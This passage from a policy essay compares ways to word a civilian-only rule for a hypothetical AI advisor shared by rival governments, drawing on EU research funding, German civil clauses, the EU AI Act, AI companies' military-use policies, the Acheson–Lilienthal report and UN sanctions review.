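The clause has come under pressure even as a way of dividing budgets. On 30 September 2025, research ministers said they wanted to allow projects with both civil and military uses, subject to conditions (Agence Europe's *European ministers in favour of implementing dual-use projects in Horizon Europe programme*). Eight days later the Council of the EU, where member governments negotiate, backed an exception to the civil clause in the current programme, according to SwissCore's *From dual use innovation to research security*. The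 Commission then changed the 2026 plans of the European Innovation Council, the part of Horizon Europe that backs new companies. The Brussels Times' *EU innovation funding shifts gears, backs defence, dual-use tech development* reports that this opened EU research and innovation funding to defence technology for the first time. Small companies developing technology with both uses can apply for grants up to €2.5 million and investments up to €30 million, in fields such as AI and advanced materials.

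The next programme, due to start in 2028, would go further. In June 2026 the Council agreed that the European Innovation Council should be able to fund defence projects, with a cap on the funding (Science|Business' *Partial agreement on the next Horizon Europe sets Council on collision course*). The European University Association (EUA) objects that the Council's text allows projects with no civilian use and spreads dual-use considerations beyond a clearly defined part of the programme. The association would prefer to confine dual-use work to specific, labelled calls for proposals.

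This is still a negotiating position. Martel Innovate's *EU Council agrees negotiating position on next research framwork programme FP10* listed a European Parliament vote expected on 5 October 2026 and talks between the institutions expected to start in mid-October. Policymakers hope to settle the EU's long-term budget, on which the programme depends, by the end of the year.

A cap, unlike a ban, lets members negotiate a percentage without debating the principle. The shared advisor's members could allow, say, one military question in fifty, but someone would still have to decide which questions were military.

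### German universities and a ban on the ban

Dozens of German universities have adopted a *Zivilklausel*, or civil clause. The academic senate of the University of Bremen passed an early one in 1986. The senate rejected any part in research with a military use or aim, and called on university members to refuse topics and money that "can serve" armaments. That wording is as broad as "any military purpose", since almost any engineering can serve armaments.

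The clauses are less binding than they seem. Germany's constitution protects freedom of research, so a university cannot easily forbid a professor's project. Most clauses leave the judgement to the researchers, sometimes with help from a committee. The Technical University of Darmstadt, for instance, asks researchers to consider a project's purpose and take doubtful cases to an ethics commission. The evidence is again mostly what the researchers say about their own work.

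In 2011, OHB, a local company that had built reconnaissance satellites for the German armed forces, offered to pay for a professorship in space technology at the University of Bremen. OHB's head wanted the university to drop its civil clause, but the university's senate reaffirmed it in January 2012. The state of Bremen later amended its higher education law to require civil clauses.

Bavaria's parliament, by contrast, passed a law in July 2024 that prohibits universities from restricting research to civilian uses and allows the German armed forces and NATO allies to use the results. Few if any Bavarian universities had such a restriction, so the ban was largely a precaution. Opponents, including the education workers' union GEW, challenged the law before the state's constitutional court in 2025.

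Both states belong to the same country and rely on the same army, but they disagree about whether researchers should help it. A better definition of "military" would not settle that disagreement.

### AI rules that leave armies out

Public rules on AI also often use the word "civilian" or "non-military", but generally to mark where the rule stops applying. The EU's AI Act of 2024 does not apply to AI systems that people supply or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The Act leaves such systems to other law rather than forbidding them.

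The word "exclusively" raises the question of what happens when one system serves both purposes. The act's introductory text gives fairly detailed answers:

| Supplied for | Used for | Does the act apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Military purposes only | Military work | No |
| Military purposes only | Police or humanitarian work, even temporarily | Yes, and the user must make sure the system complies |
| Military and civilian purposes | Civilian work | Yes |
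| Military and civilian purposes | Military work | The supplier must comply, but the military use is exempt |
| Civilian purposes only | Military work | Not to that use |

The act would therefore cover a general-purpose advisor as a product, but not an army that consulted it. This is workable for a mixed system because the supplier meets the civilian standard once and nobody has to sort individual questions. But the exemption, like Euratom's for naval reactors, gives an army a reason to declare its military use, which a civilian-only rule would not do.

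In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international body that would cover only civilian AI. It would certify countries, not companies, for enforcing agreed safety standards. Certified countries would refuse imports whose supply chains included uncertified AI, and could stop selling specialised chips to uncertified countries. Leaving out military AI makes the plan easier to negotiate, because militaries would not have to give foreigners access to their computers.

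Trager and colleagues model their proposal partly on the International Civil Aviation Organization. The 1944 convention that created the organization covers civil aircraft and excludes state aircraft, which it defines as those "used in military, customs and police services". An aircraft normally flies for one service at a time, and its markings and flight plan help to show which. An AI model can serve a hospital and an army at the same time. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, call the gap between civilian and military applications of modern AI "unusually small". A certified country could meet every civilian standard and run the same model for its air force. This would be consistent with the proposal, which aims at safety and not at keeping armies equal.

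The United Nations drew a similar boundary in August 2025, when the General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The resolution confines the panel to the "non-military domain" but does not define that term. Diplomats discuss military AI separately, in the committee that deals with disarmament.

A panel that summarises research can respect this boundary fairly easily. Its members can report how well AI systems find flaws in software without discussing which of those flaws an intelligence agency might exploit. They choose their own topics, and a misjudged paragraph would do little damage because the research is mostly public already. The limit does not restrict readers, however, who may include general staffs. The shared advisor, by contrast, would have to give a particular government a new and specific answer, so its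 reviewers would face many more hard cases under the same wording.

### Companies replace a broad ban with named acts

Until January 2024, OpenAI had something closer to a true civilian-only rule. Its usage policy prohibited activity with a high risk of physical harm, and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported that a rewrite on 10 January removed "military and warfare" but kept a ban on developing or using weapons.

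One reason OpenAI gave for dropping the word "military" from its policy was its work with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software that critical infrastructure depends on. A spokesperson told Army Technology that it was not clear whether the old wording would have allowed this work. The sponsor was military, but most of the people who would benefit were civilians. OpenAI found the word too uncertain to keep, even though it had written the rule itself and could interpret it as it liked.

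That may not have been the only reason. Defence contracts are lucrative, and in 2023 OpenAI would not tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the old ban. If the word had been the only difficulty, OpenAI could have exempted defensive security work and kept the rest of the ban. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, told The Intercept that the narrower wording might let the company support military operations as long as it avoided weapons development. She thought it would be disingenuous to separate a weapon from the command systems around it.

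In 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, Google promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms, but explicitly left open other military work, such as cybersecurity and training. It dropped these exclusions in February 2025. In its new principles, it promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law. The executives who announced them cited global competition for leadership in AI.

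OpenAI later agreed to much broader use of its models by the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the department may use the models "for all lawful purposes", with three exceptions: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions.

The contract is narrower than that list. It bars the AI from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that current policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which a commander can exercise by deciding to deploy a weapon that then picks its own targets. The contract might therefore permit such a weapon.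 OpenAI replies that its models run only in the cloud, while a fully autonomous weapon would need one on board. That is a fair practical objection, but a weapon with a reliable data link might be able to use a model in the cloud.

The surveillance clause depends on intent. After criticism, the parties added that the system "shall not be intentionally used" for domestic surveillance of Americans, including deliberate tracking through data the government has bought. An analyst who collected such data by accident would presumably not violate the clause.

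OpenAI has better evidence of compliance than most of the institutions discussed so far. It keeps its safety software running on the system and expects automated classifiers and staff with security clearance to detect forbidden uses. The members of a shared advisor could do the same, since every question would pass through their own machine. A classifier could recognise a request to track a named citizen but would have more trouble with a question about the pump.

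In its principles for national security partnerships, OpenAI also declines to separate offence from defence, because people can describe the same operation as either, depending on its purpose, context and intended effects. The delegates at Geneva had the same trouble in 1932. OpenAI's solution is to build up precedents case by case, as judges do. One company can do that under its own authority, but rivals sharing an advisor would first have to agree on who decides the cases.

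### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Another company, Anthropic, faced consequences in 2026 for keeping even narrow limits on the use of its Claude models, which it had supplied to American defence and intelligence agencies since 2024. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes these limits. The usage policy for defence work allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic could not directly see how the defence department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the policy, so it relied on the department's promise to follow it.

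In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. The company gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values and that current AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. He added that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence. Neither reason is an objection to military work as such, and the one about weapons could stop applying as the technology improves.

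The two sides argued mainly about who should decide. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but told the company that the department's other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. Caspar Weinberger took much the same position on the space station in 1987. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth moved to label the company a supply chain risk, which shut it out of defence contracts.

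Even a short list of named acts has doubtful cases, and the meaning of these limits caused some trouble as well. The Congressional Research Service mentions reports that American forces used Claude in the January operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan president, and that the department grew worried after Anthropic asked about its uses of the model. Amodei maintains in his statement that Anthropic never objected to any particular operation. However, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the federal appeals court in Washington found that the parties had disagreed over whether the contract barred Claude from an ongoing overseas operation.

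The courts have so far reached opposite results under different statutes. On 27 August the district court in California ruled mostly for Anthropic, finding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and that there was no evidence Anthropic would sabotage its own model. On 25 September the appeals court voted two to one to uphold a separate designation. The majority reasoned that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and that the president and the defence secretary must weigh such risks.

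On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

The limits that Anthropic and OpenAI have kept would do little for rivals who share an advisor. All eight sample questions would pass them, including the one about the submarine, and so would a request for a plan to invade a neighbour. The companies wrote these limits for models that can act on their own or sift millions of records, whereas the advisor only answers questions. Simmons-Edler and colleagues offer a criterion that would suit the advisor better. They want extra oversight of AI that contributes to decisions or advice on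 using lethal force, whatever its designers intended. Under a rule based on that criterion, reviewers would block a question about which bridge to bomb but still allow one about how to design the bomber.

### Largely the same governments, different clauses

These cases suggest that civilian-only clauses last until the work becomes valuable to armies. Horizon Europe's clause loosened as European governments rearmed, and OpenAI's disappeared as the Pentagon became interested in language models. But fear of Russia and China was also growing, and it might have weakened these clauses even if the technology had stayed the same.

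CERN helps to separate the two explanations. Many of the governments that now let the European Space Agency work on defence, and that want defence projects in Horizon Europe, also sit on CERN's council. They fear Russia, yet they have left CERN's military clause alone. Instead, in November 2024 CERN ended its cooperation with Russia, which had never been a member, and several hundred scientists at Russian institutes lost their access. A bad enough political climate can evidently break up a collaboration without changing its rule, and the rule seems to come under pressure mainly when armies want what it forbids.

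The comparison is imperfect because CERN's wording is also stricter and its results are public. Bremen's senate and Anthropic also show that an institution can keep a clause under pressure if it is willing to turn down money or fight in court, but neither was a government being asked to give up its own military advantage.

A shared advisor would have far more military value from the start than particle physics has ever had, and its successes would increase the pressure to put it to military use. If it designed a vaccine in a week, general staffs would want to know what it could do for them. Members could require unanimity to amend the civilian-only clause, but the European Space Agency moved towards defence work without amending its convention.

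## Seven ways to write the rule, tested on the same questions

Whatever wording the members chose, their armed forces would look for ways around it. The drafters could at least pick a wording whose weaknesses they knew beforehand. These seven clauses cover the main approaches that governments and companies have tried:

1. **Barred subjects.** No member may ask about a subject on the attached list, which covers weapons, submarine quieting, code-breaking, heat-resistant engine materials and large-scale field logistics.
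2. **Declared purpose.** A member may ask any question for which it declares a civilian purpose.
3. **Asker.** No armed force, defence ministry or intelligence agency, and nobody acting for one, may ask a question.
4. **Purpose and lists.** A member may ask a question only for a civilian purpose that justifies its subject and level of detail, and must give evidence of that purpose if the subject is on the attached list.
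5. **Advantage threshold.** No member may receive an answer that experts would generally expect to increase its military advantage over another member by more than an agreed amount within five years.
6. **Named dangers.** No member may ask for help with making nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, finding another member's missile submarines or breaking ciphers in use, but members may ask any other question, including a military one.
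7. **Panel.** A question is civilian if a panel appointed by the members decides, by a two-thirds vote, that it is.

The fourth clause uses the same list as the first, but only to decide which questions need evidence.

### Verdicts on the eight questions

Each verdict below is for a question that a civilian ministry sends with a plausible civilian reason and no supporting evidence. "Undecided" means that competent reviewers could not reach a verdict from that information and the clause alone.

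| Question | Barred subjects | Declared purpose | Asker | Purpose and lists | Advantage threshold | Named dangers | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat yields | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Undecided |
| Turbine alloy | Barred | Allowed | Allowed | Undecided | Undecided | Allowed | Undecided |
| River negotiation | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Undecided |
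| Tax reform | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Undecided |
| Vaccine | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Undecided |
| Earthquake supplies | Barred | Allowed | Allowed | Undecided | Undecided | Allowed | Undecided |
| Quieter pump | Barred | Allowed | Allowed | Undecided | Barred | Allowed | Undecided |
| Number theory | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |

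The panel clause doesn't settle any of the questions because it doesn't specify how the panel should vote. Nobody doubts that a panel would pass the wheat question, but that is a prediction about how its members would vote, and it doesn't follow from the clause.

The asker clause depends only on who sends the question. If a defence ministry had sent the same eight questions, the clause would bar them all, including the one about wheat. The threshold clause bars the pump question whoever asks it, assuming members would set the threshold low enough to catch it.

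The turbine alloy gets three different verdicts. The subject list bars it because any useful answer would exceed a threshold that good current alloys already meet. The purpose clause would require the ministry to show evidence, such as a contract for an airliner engine, but even genuine evidence might not keep the alloy out of fighter jets. Experts applying the threshold clause would disagree about timing. New engine alloys have often taken a decade or more to reach service, which would put the military gain outside the five-year limit, but the advisor could shorten that time by helping with the testing.

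The list's logistics entry can block the earthquake question, even though the work is plainly humanitarian. If the drafters narrowed the entry to "military logistics", a general staff could get around it by asking about an earthquake, because a plan for 50,000 people would also suit an army corps. The purpose clause works better here, because other governments can use seismographs to confirm that an earthquake happened. They could not confirm that a ministry asking about a future earthquake was really preparing for one.

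The first six clauses allow the river question, even though good advice on the opening offer could directly cost another member money. The advice isn't military, so none of those clauses gives the neighbour grounds to object. Under the panel clause, the question might be blocked, because the neighbour could have a seat on the panel and would have an obvious reason to vote no. If the neighbour had to stand aside, the verdict might depend on how many of its friends were on the panel that month.

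To judge the number theory question, reviewers would need to know what a proof would lead to before anyone had one. The subject list allows the question because a conjecture about numbers is not code-breaking. Adding "number theory" to the list would bar much harmless mathematics. Under the named-dangers clause, the verdict depends on whether the conjecture concerns the mathematics behind a cipher in use. According to Anthropic, the weaknesses that it and OpenAI found in 2026 do not affect the newest American encryption standards, which rest on different mathematics. Reviewers would therefore need to know which branch of mathematics each widely used cipher depends on, and keep that knowledge current as organisations changed ciphers.

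### Ratings on the four tests

| Clause | Clear meaning | Applicable before the answer | Verifiable by rivals | Sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barred subjects | Good: a subject is usually either on the list or not | Good: reviewers need only the question and the list | Good: rivals can repeat the check from the log | Poor: new inventions and economic gains escape it |
| Declared purpose | Fair: most stated purposes are plainly civilian or military | Good: reviewers only read a declaration | Poor: the log contains what the asker chose to write | Poor: one answer can serve many purposes |
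| Asker | Good: most official bodies are plainly military or civilian | Good: reviewers check the sender | Fair: rivals can confirm who sent a question, but not for whom | Poor: a ministry can pass the answer to the navy later |
| Purpose and lists | Fair: clear at the extremes and vague in between | Fair: reviewers can see excess detail but will weigh evidence differently | Fair: rivals can check a ship or a budget, but not an intention | Poor: the purpose can change once the asker has read the answer |
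| Advantage threshold | Poor: military advantage has no agreed unit | Poor: experts' forecasts differ | Poor: nobody can observe what a refused answer would have done | Fair: it covers fast gains but not slow ones |
| Named dangers | Good: the banned acts are few and specific | Good: most questions are nowhere near them | Good: rivals can repeat most checks from the log | Poor: members can strengthen conventional forces freely |
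| Panel | Poor: the wording gives no guidance | Fair: a verdict always comes in time, but a second panel might disagree | Good: rivals can see how the panel voted | Unknown: it depends on the votes |

None of the clauses rates "good" on sufficiency, partly because every clause with definite content allows the tax reform, and a government can spend the extra revenue on warships. The threshold clause comes closest because it is the only one aimed at advantage itself, but it is also the hardest to apply.

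Some versions of the rule also have weaknesses that their good ratings don't reflect. Rivals can check the panel's vote, for example, but not whether the panel was right. The asker clause is easy to apply but would exclude useful work by armies. The US Army Corps of Engineers, which looks after dams and harbours across the United States, could not ask the advisor about floods.

The named-dangers clause does well on three tests but fails the fourth. That failure matters less if members only want to prevent the worst outcomes, such as a new germ weapon or a surprise attack on missile submarines.

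### The line that American planners drew in 1946

The idea of naming the dangerous activities and leaving the rest alone is older than the IAEA. In January 1946, a State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants, led by David Lilienthal, how the world could control atomic energy. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, now better known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) began with the most obvious plan, in which every country could develop atomic energy, a treaty would outlaw the bomb, and inspectors would look for cheating. The consultants unanimously concluded that this offered "no prospect of security".

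They thought inspection was vital as part of a larger system but hopeless as the only safeguard. Because civilian and military nuclear work overlap so much, inspectors would constantly question a government's good faith. One type of uranium enrichment plant alone might need 300 inspectors, who would have to check individual people as well as instruments. Inspectors would also fall behind the science, since they could not search intelligently for a factory that used a principle they had never heard of.

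*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed giving the dangerous activities to an international authority and leaving the safe ones to countries and companies. It counts an activity as dangerous if, either as built or after "subtle alterations", it solves one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235, and turning it into a weapon.

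| Dangerous | Safe |
|---|---|
| Prospecting for, mining and refining uranium | Using radioactive tracers in medicine and science |
| Enriching uranium | Running small research reactors on denatured fuel |
| Making and separating plutonium | Running large power reactors on denatured fuel, with some supervision |
| Research on atomic explosives | |

"Denatured" fuel contained added material that made it hard to use in a bomb. The consultants wanted safety to depend on physical facts rather than the operator's intentions. They called the large power reactors marginal. A country that seized the fuel from one might need two or three years to make a few weapons, which they considered slow and conspicuous enough.

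Members who share an advisor could apply the same reasoning to each named danger. For example, they would list the main problems in making a germ weapon and bar any question whose answer would solve one. They could allow questions whose answers would still leave years of visible work to do. Barnard and colleagues also insisted that the controllers know as much about the work as the operators, and here the members would be both controllers and operators.

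The consultants expected their line to move, and warned that a control agency deserves confidence only if it can keep re-examining it. The public soon misunderstood how much safety denaturing gave, so a group of experts had to issue a further statement, which is reproduced with *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. Secrecy had kept the technical facts out of the original report. Members of a shared advisor might have the same difficulty explaining a refusal. Denaturing has held up reasonably well for uranium, since power stations still run on fuel too dilute for a bomb, but not for plutonium, almost all of which the IAEA now treats as usable in an explosive.

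As a precedent, the report has two weaknesses. Governments never tried the plan, because the Soviet Union rejected the version that the United States took to the United Nations later in 1946. Barnard and colleagues also based their confidence on the fact that atomic energy on a useful scale requires uranium. If such energy could come from "clay or iron", they wrote, protection would be vastly more difficult. Some of the named dangers, such as nuclear weapons, similarly require a few identifiable steps. Others could come from many kinds of research. A government might find a rival's submarines with better sonar, but also with a better model of ocean currents or a new statistical method for noisy data.

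### When a detailed list is worth writing

Keeping a list up to date takes a lot of negotiation, and members could avoid much of it by writing something vague and deciding cases as they arose. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow analysed this as a choice between rules and standards. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), he explains that lawmakers settle the content of a rule before people act, while courts or officials settle the content of a standard afterwards. His *General Characteristics of Rules* (1997) gives the example of water pollution. A rule might list the chemicals that nobody may release, while a standard might ban the release of "hazardous substances" and leave a court to decide which those are.

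A rule takes more work to write than a standard, but less work each time somebody applies it. Kaplow concludes that rules tend to be better for conduct that happens often, and standards for conduct so varied that any particular case is rare. For example, it makes sense to study dry-cleaning fluid once and tell every dry cleaner how to dispose of it, but the same study might be wasted on a chemical that hardly anyone uses.

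Suppose an entry on a list costs F hours to negotiate and r hours to apply to each question, while reviewers without the entry would need s hours per question. Over n questions the entry saves time if

F + rn < sn, or n > F / (s − r)

If diplomats and engineers need 2,000 hours to agree on an entry for turbine alloys, and the entry cuts the review of each question about them from 12 hours to 2, it takes 200 questions to save the time spent on the entry. If the members sent 10,000 questions a year, at least 2% would have to be about turbine alloys to save that time within a year.

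A government would probably not ask a superhuman advisor the same question twice, and if members shared the answers, nobody else would need to ask it either. But ministries would ask similar questions, such as those about wheat on different soils or alloys for different engines. A detailed list entry for each such kind of question could be worth the effort. A list would help least with questions that nobody had thought to ask before, which would often be the most valuable.

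The advisor's answers would also make the lists obsolete. Once it had described an alloy that could withstand another hundred degrees, engineers everywhere would start from that alloy, and members would have to renegotiate the threshold. If that happened every 50 questions, the benefits of the entry in the example would never outweigh its burdens.

Kaplow notes that his analysis mainly concerns conduct that courts judge afterwards. Under a licensing system, officials decide before the act, so the advance guidance that rules give matters less, although officials still save work by deciding a whole class of cases at once. He also notes that a precise rule can help people evade it, as in tax law. A ministry that knew the exact threshold could ask for an alloy just below it and have its own engineers do the rest.

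*Escaping the Agreement Trap* (2026) offers some evidence on how much detail helps. It studied moderation decisions on AskReddit, a large discussion forum whose moderators have refined their rules for more than a decade. Under the headline rules alone, 18.2% of decisions were ambiguous. A second layer of detail reduced this to 8.8%, and a third only to 7.4%. The improvement came mostly from decisions to remove a post, of which 32.0% were ambiguous under the headline rules and 10.2% under the full rules. A moderator needs a specific rule to justify a removal, but can approve a post because no rule forbids it.

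If a shared advisor worked the same way, a moderately detailed text would give members most of the benefit, and the detail would matter mainly for refusals. But the forum is an easy case, because its moderators broadly want the same thing and no government's military depends on their decisions.

### Bans, a free list and a panel

Members could combine clauses, banning a few named dangers outright, letting plainly civilian subjects through without review, and sending only the doubtful questions to a panel. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a similar division for AI agents that carry out business transactions. In advance, the responsible person writes clauses that settle most acts automatically, and the system refers certain classes of act to that person.

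The United Nations ran a design close to this one in Iraq. From 1996, Iraq could sell oil under sanctions and spend the money on civilian goods, but a committee of Security Council members reviewed many of the purchases, and any member could put a contract on hold. Members often cited possible dual use or missing specifications, and the goods they put on hold included diesel locomotives, according to UN News' *Iraq*. By late June 2002, they had 2,202 applications on hold, worth more than $5.4 billion.

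In May 2002 the Security Council adopted a written list of dual-use goods and a new procedure, set out in United Nations' *Security Council Approves List of Revised Sanctions on Iraq* (2002). Military goods remained banned. UN weapons inspectors and the IAEA checked every other application against the list, and only the listed items went to the committee. These experts and the committee each had ten working days to respond, and silence counted as approval. In October the committee added a list of just under 6,000 items exempt from the experts' review, including food, basic medicines, seeds, fertilisers and furniture (UN News' *Iraq* (2002)).

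After the change, the experts rechecked 1,860 of the held applications and found no listed items in 969 of them (52%), according to the UN Security Council's *Annual report of the Security Council Committee established by resolution 661 (1990)* (2003). The goods released included medicines, generators and pumps. Of the 4,563 applications processed under the new procedure by the end of the year, only 4.2% contained a listed item.

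This is the best evidence that a written list can settle many disputes about dual use between governments that distrust each other. It doesn't show that the released goods were harmless, since the list was a political compromise. The experts also still had questions about 753 of the held applications, so the list left much doubt unresolved. The items they did find included veterinary vaccines and corrosion-resistant pumps, but most were heavy vehicles, and a relief plan for 50,000 people would need many of those.

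If the advisor's panel also saw 4.2% of 10,000 questions a year, it would have 420 cases, or about eight a week. But at least four of the eight sample questions (the alloy, the earthquake supplies, the pump and the number theory) would probably need a panel, and at that rate it would have 5,000 cases a year. The true share would presumably be lower, because the sample deliberately includes hard questions. It could still exceed 4.2%, because Iraq's list covered goods that already existed, while much of what people asked a superhuman advisor would be new.

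Copying the Iraqi procedure's rule that silence means approval would be dangerous. The UN could use that rule partly because its agents checked the goods as they arrived at the border. No one would check the advisor's answers in this way, so silence from its panel would have to mean refusal or further delay. A member could then block a rival's question just by keeping the panel from voting.

### Moving the dispute to the panel

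Critics say the panel clause only moves the disagreement from the text to the people who apply it, and they have a good case if the clause stands alone. Shiner (2011), in *Hart on Judicial Discretion*, recalls Hart's distinction between law and a game of "scorer's discretion", in which the score is whatever the scorer decides. He also explains Frederick Schauer's point that vague wording transfers power to whoever applies it. A sergeant ordered to take the five most experienced soldiers on patrol has some room for judgement, but a sergeant who may take any five has all the power over who goes. The panel clause gives its panel the same power as the second sergeant.

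That vagueness would also make the clause easy to sign. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that lawmakers agree more readily on ambiguous wording, because each can expect their preferred meaning to prevail, but that such wording is harder to interpret and enforce later. Members would face that difficulty every week.

In Iraq, the dispute moved to the committee. In a letter circulated by the United Nations (2001), Iraq's government accused the United States and Britain of blocking humanitarian goods on "the flimsiest of grounds" by calling them dual-use. The United States and Britain said they would not clear goods Iraq could use for prohibited purposes. Syria, which was on the Security Council in 2002, hoped the new list would end political blocking. The list removed thousands of contracts from dispute. But Iraq had no vote on the committee,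 whereas a government asking the advisor a question might well sit on the panel with its rivals.

The voting rule would matter as much as the wording. Suppose a panel has ten members, and each independently objects to 5% of questions. If one objection is enough to block a question, as it was in Iraq, the panel blocks 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If a question needs seven of the ten votes to be allowed, the panel blocks only about one in a thousand. Real objections would not be independent, because allies tend to vote together. A two-thirds rule would protect askers from a single hostile member, but it could leave a frightened member unable to stop a question that everyone else would allow.

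A panel can also lose the members it most needs. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran set up a working group of the parties to review proposed sales of sensitive goods to Iran. Of the 13 proposals it considered in one reporting period, the group recommended 8 for approval, 2 were withdrawn and 3 were still under review (United Nations, 2018). The group kept meeting after the United States left the deal in 2018, and by May 2025 it had met 99 times but had no proposals left to review, according to the UN Security Council's *Report of the Joint Commission to the Security Council* (2025).

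The critics' case is weaker against a design that combines the purpose clause with the panel. If the clause told the panel what to look for, such as detail that the stated project doesn't need, the panel would be more like the sergeant told to take the most experienced soldiers. Members would still disagree about questions such as whether a research ship needs a pump that works 400 metres down, but they could settle those by asking an expert such as an oceanographer.

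Precedents would further limit the panel's freedom. Kaplow describes a precedent as partly converting a standard into a rule. After fifty rulings on pumps, reviewers would have something close to a written entry on pumps, and a panel that departed from it would have to explain why.

Kaplow asks why lawmakers wait for precedents, since courts often know little more when they set one than they did at the start. Waiting would be especially risky with the advisor, because the first wrong ruling might release a dangerous answer. Members could instead have a trial panel rule on several hundred invented questions before they switched the machine on. No government would yet have a real request at stake, but members would already know which of them had submarines, so they might still guess which rulings would favor them.
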